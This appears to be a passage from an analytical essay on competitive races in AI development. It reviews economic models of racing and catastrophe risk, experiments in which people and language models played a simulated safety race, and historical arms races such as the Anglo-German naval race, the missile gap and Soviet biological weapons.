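The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having systems of a given capability, and it accrues every month. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. Summing *λ* over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

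A company that goes slower therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

Each company chooses a fixed share of computing power for research to maximise

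exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π).

The first factor is the chance that no company causes a catastrophe. The second reduces the value of later rewards, where *r* is the monthly discount rate and *T* is the company's arrival date. *B* is what the company is worth if it survives, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the company's chance of winning it. Arriving earlier raises *p*. In Gan's main case, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

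Gan then asks how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before companies will accept it. Under a common rule, the prize goes to one of them whatever the speed, so the reduction only has to exceed the discount rate *r*. Each of *N* racing companies bears only one *N*th of the hazard it adds, which raises the requirement to *Nr*. Competition for the prize raises it further, to

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

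where *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, the results are:

| | Common rule | Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | Racing for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | 0.25% | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| Computing power used for capability research | 0.06% | 0.33% | 50% |
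| Length of the takeoff period | 69 months | 55 months | 18 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 6% | 12% | 75% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed before or after companies are made to bear all the hazard they create. In the table, removing it first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first had to bear all the hazard while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap. Racing at full speed requires both forces, because companies that ignore most of the danger they cause respond more strongly to the prize.

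Much of the benefit of the common rule also comes from a very long delay. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best version would give a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and a judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the risk to 40%. He assumed the growth of computing power, a discount rate of 3% a year, and a prize worth half of what the companies stand to gain. He also assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. He then fitted the productivity of safety research to reproduce the 40%, and fitted *κ* so that racing companies would choose that 50% share. The 69 months is a result, but it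 depends on all these choices.

If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if Gan does it first and 20% if he does it second.

If the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* makes companies choose the assumed research share. Even without competition, they would go faster than that share implies, because the danger is too small to deter them. This is a serious limitation, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 5% to 10%, though these estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff.

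The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month at a dangerous level then adds so much risk that companies have more reason to hurry through it. If Gan keeps *κ* at its original value, companies in a nine- or twelve-month takeoff use as much computing power for research as the model allows.

The model also leaves out customer revenue during the race, and its companies cannot change their research shares in response to events. The model is better evidence about why companies race than about how many months a common rule would add.

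### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan held one of the three companies at a low research share and let the other two respond. The last column compares the resulting reduction in risk with the reduction if all three had the same limit.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
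| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even when one company almost stops, its rivals continue at a substantial pace. They finish the takeoff after about 20 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. This supports the companies' claim that stopping alone would barely delay powerful AI. The risk still falls from 75% to 57%, mostly because there is one fewer dangerous developer. It would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all.

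Rivals could also respond to restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model, when companies are moving at nearly equal speeds and one slows down, its rivals slow down too if Π/*B*, the ratio of the prize to what each company keeps regardless of who wins, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of companies. They speed up if the ratio is smaller. With three companies, the threshold is 3. The ratio in Gan's main case is exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one company has no effect on its rivals' speed. Rivals in the model also gain no staff or chips when a company slows down, although in practice they might hire its researchers and rent its unused computing power.

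The effect of adding a third company to a race between two depends on how the model accounts for hazard. In the main case, Gan keeps the industry's total hazard at a given speed constant and divides it among the companies. Two racing companies then finish in 27.7 months with a 53% risk, and three finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. Four would devote the maximum possible share to research and finish in 14.6 months with an 81% risk.

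Gan warns that this accounting does not estimate the danger from an actual additional developer. For that purpose, it makes more sense to give each developer its own fixed hazard. Under that assumption, his equations imply that two companies would take about 20 months, with a risk of roughly 56%. Adding the third company brings arrival forward by only about two months, instead of almost ten, but still adds nearly 20 percentage points of risk.

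Gan also finds that publishing all capability research immediately would slow every company to the pace of the common rule. If every discovery reaches all the companies at once, none can get ahead, so there is no contest. Each company's research also advances the whole industry, so the company bears all the hazard it adds. In practice, a company would keep its lead for as long as it delayed publication, and could do other research in private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would also benefit from publication. Monitoring the share of computing power that companies devote to safety would not help those rivals, because the companies' discoveries would remain secret.

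### When rivals can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two identical companies that can each set their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safe level of capability rises at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. If the leading company exceeds that level, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

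A company's own progress makes its profits grow at rate *α*, while its rival's progress reduces them at the smaller rate *β*. If both slow from full speed to the safe pace, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one slows alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how these amounts compare with the hazard rate, averaged in a way that reflects the rising danger of a long race:

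1. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its own behaviour, and lasting restraint is not.
2. If it is between the two amounts, both racing and joint restraint are equilibria.
3. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off slowing together. But a leader that slows while its rival races, then races again once the rival catches up, receives 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. In this example, slowing is more profitable for the leader only if the rival will also slow down after catching up.

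Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour restraint. But when the danger rises in proportion to how far the leader's capability exceeds the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability. Companies may therefore need an agreement to move from the racing equilibrium to the restrained one, even if both would gain from the move.

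Such an agreement is harder to keep when companies can hide unreleased models. If a company releases models six months after developing them, and the safe pace is half of full speed, it can secretly build a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep to the agreement only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten it.

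This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so news that a rival is close can only encourage them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also punish a rival that breaks an understanding. Information about progress is therefore more useful when companies have an understanding to enforce.

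In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about unilateral restraint. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, some of the resources shift from safety to speed. But if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, according to an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

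Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of companies, companies race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while building it. It doesn't justify their decision, because the calculation covers only the company's own gains and losses.

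### What changes if one company is more careful

Most of these models cannot be used to test the claim that a more careful company makes the race safer. All companies are equally careful in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong and colleagues give their teams different capabilities but the same enmity and view of disaster. A team in their model is safer only when it has a larger lead.

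Two models include developers that differ in how careful they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* includes a cautious public developer, whose entry can improve the outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), some teams always follow safety precautions and others never do. Teams share the market in proportion to their speed. Against one careful rival, a team that doubles its speed by ignoring safety would get two thirds of the market instead of half. Judged by expected market share alone, ignoring safety is the better choice unless it brings more than a 25% chance of disaster. But in this model a disaster harms only the teams that took risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could also destroy the careful ones.

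The model by Armstrong and colleagues can show what happens if one company refuses to cut corners. Suppose two companies are racing, enmity is 0.6, and the careful one always keeps its safety level at 0.9. If the careful company is 0.3 behind in capability, its rival can take full precautions and still win. An ordinary company in the same position would have pushed the rival's safety level down to 0.5.

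If the careful company is 0.3 ahead, its rival gains by lowering its safety to just under 0.6, which is enough to win. The chance of disaster is then about 40%. That is lower than the 50% risk with an ordinary leader, but higher than if the careful company had stayed out, because the rival would have had no reason to cut corners. The careful company wins only if it leads by at least 0.54, and an ordinary company with that lead would be just as careful. If several ordinary companies were already competing, the careful one would probably make less difference, because the others would be cutting corners anyway.

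In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful company lowers the risk by winning. In Gan's model, every developer can cause one. Suppose three equally dangerous companies are racing at full speed with a total risk of 75%, and a fourth joins that is half as dangerous as each of them. If each company's hazard is fixed and nobody changes speed, the total risk rises to 80%. If the fourth company instead replaced one of the three, the risk would fall to about 68%. To justify joining the race, a company that says it is safer than its rivals therefore also has to show that it replaces a rival or makes its rivals safer.

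The newcomer could cancel out the danger it adds by making each of the other three developers one sixth less hazardous. With Gan's figures, this would take about two months' worth of extra safety knowledge, provided the others had it from the start. Because that is a modest amount, the race to the top is more plausible than the risk from an extra developer alone would suggest.

But rivals would use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. Instead they put more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. In his other cases with more productive safety research, a faster race also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. The newcomer would therefore have to provide more than two months' worth of knowledge, and still more if its arrival made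 the others speed up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable system, so only the leader can reduce it by pausing while its rival continues. A leader that cared about harm to others as well as its own profits would pause more readily. But the most capable system would still be at least as advanced as the one the rival would have built alone at the same speed. So unless the leader's pause also persuades the rival to slow down, it can remove only the danger that the leader's own lead created.

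## What experiments with people and AI models in simulated races found

Mathematical models of races rest on assumptions about how competitors respond to one another. Experimenters can observe those responses by paying people to compete. Fernández Domingos and Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), using a game in which the faster choice pays more but can leave the winner with nothing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded part of the work.

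### How the game worked

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy" against the company of a randomly assigned, anonymous stranger.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Both players then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

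A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied companies each faced the same kind of risk. A company that lost the race faced no such risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

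Here is an invented race of the shortest possible length:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

Company A falls behind, catches up and wins by half a step. With the prize, it has 108.4 points. It chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so with a maximum risk of 60% it has a 36% chance of losing all its points. Its expected score is therefore about 69 points. Company B keeps its 6.6 points whatever happens to A.

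### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each player pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict who would choose Unsafe in the race.

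The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more than in the other two groups. But the groups played on different dates, and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

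The invented race helps to explain why such a large change in risk had so little effect. If A had known that the fifth round would be the last, choosing Unsafe instead of Safe would have raised its expected earnings from 55 to 102 points at a maximum risk of 10%, from 43 to 69 at 60%, and from 36 to 50 at 90%. One more Unsafe choice would have added only part of the maximum risk, while raising A's share of the prize from half to all of it.

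In the two riskier versions, players would still have done better if both had shown restraint. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. For example, if a player who chose Safe has a 50% chance of switching to Unsafe after the opponent also chose Safe, the main analysis puts that chance at about 65% after the opponent chose Unsafe. A second analysis, which accounted for differences in how much risk each pair took overall, puts it at only 57%, and the opponent's effect falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from some pairs being reckless throughout.

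Still, both estimates suggest that players tended to copy their opponents. If companies behave the same way, a company that hurries will make its rivals hurry too, which counts against the third premise of the inevitability argument. The finding also gives some hope for unilateral restraint, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so.

### Whether falling behind makes people take risks

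The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was one step further ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. If a player who was level had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step ahead would have about a 43% chance, and a player one step behind about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice.

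This pattern also did not hold in every situation. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Across all situations combined, players who were behind did not choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The effect of a player's position in the race is hard to interpret because position depends on the player's own earlier choices. Someone who often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to lead, which can hide any tendency to take risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. To measure the effect of falling behind, experimenters have to choose which players start at a disadvantage.

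*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of players competed in a simulated patent race. They chose between no research, a little and a lot, and paid for whatever they chose. Some started level, while others started ahead or behind. Players who were level did the most research, followed by leaders and then by those who were behind.

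An older patent-race experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), tested a well-known theory of races with several stages. The theory predicts that leaders invest more than followers, and that followers drop out of contention as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers did not drop out of contention as the gap widened. Level competitors did invest more near the finish, but people invested more as they progressed whether or not they were level.

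These experiments do not directly test the same behaviour, because their payoffs differ. In a patent race, effort costs money even if the player loses, so a player who is far behind can save money by giving up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, Unsafe pays more than Safe in every round, even for the loser. AI companies face both incentives, since computing power is expensive but a faster release can bring in customers straight away. A company that falls behind might therefore cut corners to catch up, or it might run out of money and drop out.

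How close the race is may matter more than who is behind. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which players paid for a chance to move one technological step ahead. The researchers set the starting positions and made competition stronger by reducing what rivals could earn when they were level. Stronger competition made level rivals spend more on research and those who were behind spend less, especially when the game was likely to end soon. Because the researchers controlled both conditions, they could show that competition caused these changes within the game. The leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so they look more like the level rivals.

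### Only the winner could lose everything

In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a reckless player who loses the race avoids the setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. B always chooses Unsafe, while A chooses Safe once and then Unsafe eight times. A finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points for certain. B wins with 118.4 points but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so its expected score is less than 12, which is lower than A's.

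Losers in the game cannot suffer setbacks, but an AI company that is behind could still be harmed by a catastrophe caused by its own systems or the leader's. If losers in the game could suffer setbacks too, players who were behind would have more reason to slow down. The game may therefore exaggerate how willing companies that are behind are to take risks.

Players might take more risks or fewer if the harm fell on outsiders. Selfish players would take more, because someone else would bear the loss, while considerate players who were willing to gamble their own £2 might take fewer if the money were a stranger's. Nobody in the experiment had to choose whether to put outsiders at risk, which is the choice that matters most for frontier research.

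### From players to companies

The players were 28 years old on average and decided alone, in a session of about 20 minutes. A company's decisions involve executives and a board. Investors can demand a faster release, and engineers can object or resign. An experiment with individual players can't show whether these people would restrain each other or each assume that somebody else is responsible for safety.

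The game also made the danger unusually clear by labelling one choice "UNSAFE" and displaying the exact risk that each player had built up. AI companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a company under pressure can persuade itself that a fast choice is also safe. But companies have options that the players lacked, such as agreeing to a common rule and inviting inspectors to check that everyone follows it.

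Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Measuring that would require a comparison group working towards the same prize without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Five were small or inexpensive models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

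In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Rates for the three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Some of the models responded much more strongly to the level of risk than people did. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices over whole races, leaving out the first round for people:

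| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 went furthest, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

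Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, all eleven occurred among the human players. Almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into two patterns, both of which began with Safe choices on each side. A model can therefore come close to the human average while behaving differently. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's next choice.

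The models were very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how a company's staff would behave.

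It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions that asked it to update the state of the race after a round.

### Adding more competitors

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

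These figures can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because adding companies also changed how many points each choice earned. In every round, the companies divided a fixed benefit of 4 points according to their speed, and each company that chose Safe lost 1 point for its precautions. If every company chose Safe, each would earn 1 point in a race of two, earn nothing in a race of four and lose 0.2 points in a race of five.

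An experiment with people provides better evidence on the effect of the number of competitors, though it did not include safety. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), as Aghion and colleagues describe, varied the number of contestants in a single-round patent race. With more contestants, each invested less but total investment rose, as Loury's model of patent races predicts.

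## What arms races between states show

Governments in an arms race often don't know what a rival is building or why, whereas players in a race staged as a laboratory experiment know the rules and see each other's moves. Historians can later compare what each side believed with what its rival was doing, and can sometimes see what happened when one side held back.

### Why states arm against each other

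Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, gave the best-known mathematical description of an arms race. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two states. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of the weapons it already has discourages it from adding more. *g* and *h* represent grievances and ambitions that would make each state arm even if its rival had no weapons.

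Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 10. Each state's armaments settle at 20, twice what it would want if its rival had none. If the first state becomes less ambitious and *g* falls to 4, it settles at 12 and its rival at 16. The rival is as ambitious as before, but it gives up four units because it has less to react to. If *k* and *l* are instead 1 or more, neither state ever stops building.

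A company that says its presence does not make rivals work faster is in effect claiming that *l* is close to zero. Even for states, *l* is hard to measure. Political scientists who fitted such equations to American and Soviet military budgets often found that a country's own past spending predicted its budget better than its rival's spending did.

States can arm against each other out of fear alone. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself makes others less safe, so they arm too, and the first state may end up no safer than before. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He also pointed out that the right policy depends on the rival's motive, because restraint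 can reassure a rival that is afraid but encourage one that wants to dominate.

### Britain and Germany after HMS Dreadnought

Germany began building a large fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would avoid a confrontation. Britain, which depended on the sea for food and trade, saw the fleet as a threat.

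In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so far ahead of earlier ones that they lost much of their value. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so it gave up part of its own lead. Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the ship through, believed other navies would soon build the same type, and he had good evidence. The United States Congress had authorised two battleships with similar guns seven months before work on Dreadnought began, though the first of them did not enter service until January 1910. The new type would have appeared even if Britain had not built it, but perhaps as much as three years later.

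Britain's new Liberal government then tried a little restraint, cutting the planned four large ships a year to three, and in 1908 to two. Germany still passed a law in 1908 that provided for four a year until 1911. The modest British cuts did not change Tirpitz's own aims.

The following year the British overreacted. The Admiralty warned that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, and they ordered eight. Tirpitz had promised some contracts early, but the ships did not arrive early, and Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service by that spring.

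British leaders correctly expected Germany to keep building but misjudged how fast. The extra ships preserved Britain's lead. By 1914 the German fleet was about 40% smaller than the Royal Navy, and Germany had begun to prioritize its army. Neither side got what it wanted from the race, since Tirpitz's fleet pushed Britain closer to France.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with a fear much like the one in the emergency argument. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler worried that he would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, reasoned that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces the passage from Rotblat's 1985 essay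 in which he says he never envisaged using the bomb, even against the Germans.

German army officials concluded in early 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. German research continued on a small scale while the American project grew into a vast industry. The Americans could not have known in 1942 that the German effort would stay small, and underestimating it could have been catastrophic, so starting their own project was a reasonable precaution.

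Continuing is harder to defend on the same grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat had already begun to doubt that Germany could finish first, since the Americans were taking so long with far greater resources. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, according to a later recollection in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

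Few of his colleagues did the same. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, and thousands of others carried on. Unlike George the chemist, he had no reason to think that a more dangerous man would take his place. Security officers confronted his superior with a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. They conceded that it was worthless, but to keep his example from spreading, they still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

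The American bomb programme was meant to keep up with Germany, but it also sped up the Soviet programme. Stalin had approved a small nuclear project during the war, and after Hiroshima he made it a top priority. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied an American design that spies had supplied. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but American work showed that it was possible and gave Soviet scientists a plan to follow. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first American test, so the bomb was never available to counter the German threat that had justified building it.

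### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were gaining a dangerous lead in missiles.

American intelligence agencies knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. In their estimate of 1959, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published, they relied partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need. Air Force intelligence expected larger numbers in later years because it believed the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. Two years later, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from the same office's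 collection, cut the figures sharply:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1959 estimate | Air Force, 1959 | September 1961 estimate | Air Force, September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 |

Even the revised figures may have been too high. The Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the United States never had fewer than they did during the supposed gap. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet engineers concentrated on its successors.

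Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number hardly mattered: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." Many Americans had their own reasons to believe him, because the threat of a large Soviet arsenal helped the Air Force argue for money and helped Democrats attack the Republican administration. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs.

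Better evidence eventually settled the question. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, that the first fully successful reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960 than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

By then the United States had already reacted. Bird and Bird report that it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after Sputnik. It had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, long after its leaders knew that the gap was imaginary. The Soviets, who had been behind, then built up their own force. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American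 missile deployments.

The American build-up wasn't the only cause. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had humiliated the Soviet leadership, and new Soviet missiles were on the way in any case. Defenders of the American programmes can fairly say that there was a race, but much of the American effort was a response to Soviet forces that existed only in American estimates. That is a strong reason not to accept a competitor's account of what its rivals are about to do.

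### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. No great power has come much closer to unilateral restraint in a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants took part under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

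This is the best historical evidence for the inevitability argument. The American decision removed a competitor and helped produce a treaty, but the remaining competitor, the Soviet Union, carried on for two decades. Its work was dangerous even in peacetime, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Beliefs about the United States still influenced the Soviet decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov saw that he could get money for modern research by presenting it as military, and he probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. According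 to former colleagues, he said the Communist Party would give no support to an offer of ten medicines but full support to an offer of one weapon.

According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed many former Soviet weapons scientists, also concluded that Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. The evidence about motives is incomplete because Soviet government documents remain classified, but it suggests that the Soviets were reacting to an American programme that no longer existed.

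That weakens the case for inevitability but doesn't refute it. If Soviet leaders could have verified that the Americans had stopped, Ovchinnikov would have lost one of his arguments, though he would still have wanted the money. The 1972 treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so neither side could check whether the other had stopped. Rivals might respond similarly to a company that slows down without letting anyone verify it.

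The United States also lost less by ending its biological weapons programme than the size of the Soviet programme suggests. It kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack, and it stopped producing techniques and dangerous strains that others might have copied or stolen. A continuing American programme seems unlikely to have made the Soviets less interested in having one.

### Whether arms races lead to war

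In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He classed a pair of states as racing if the military spending of both had grown unusually fast in the ten years before their dispute. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 (82%) led to war, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71.

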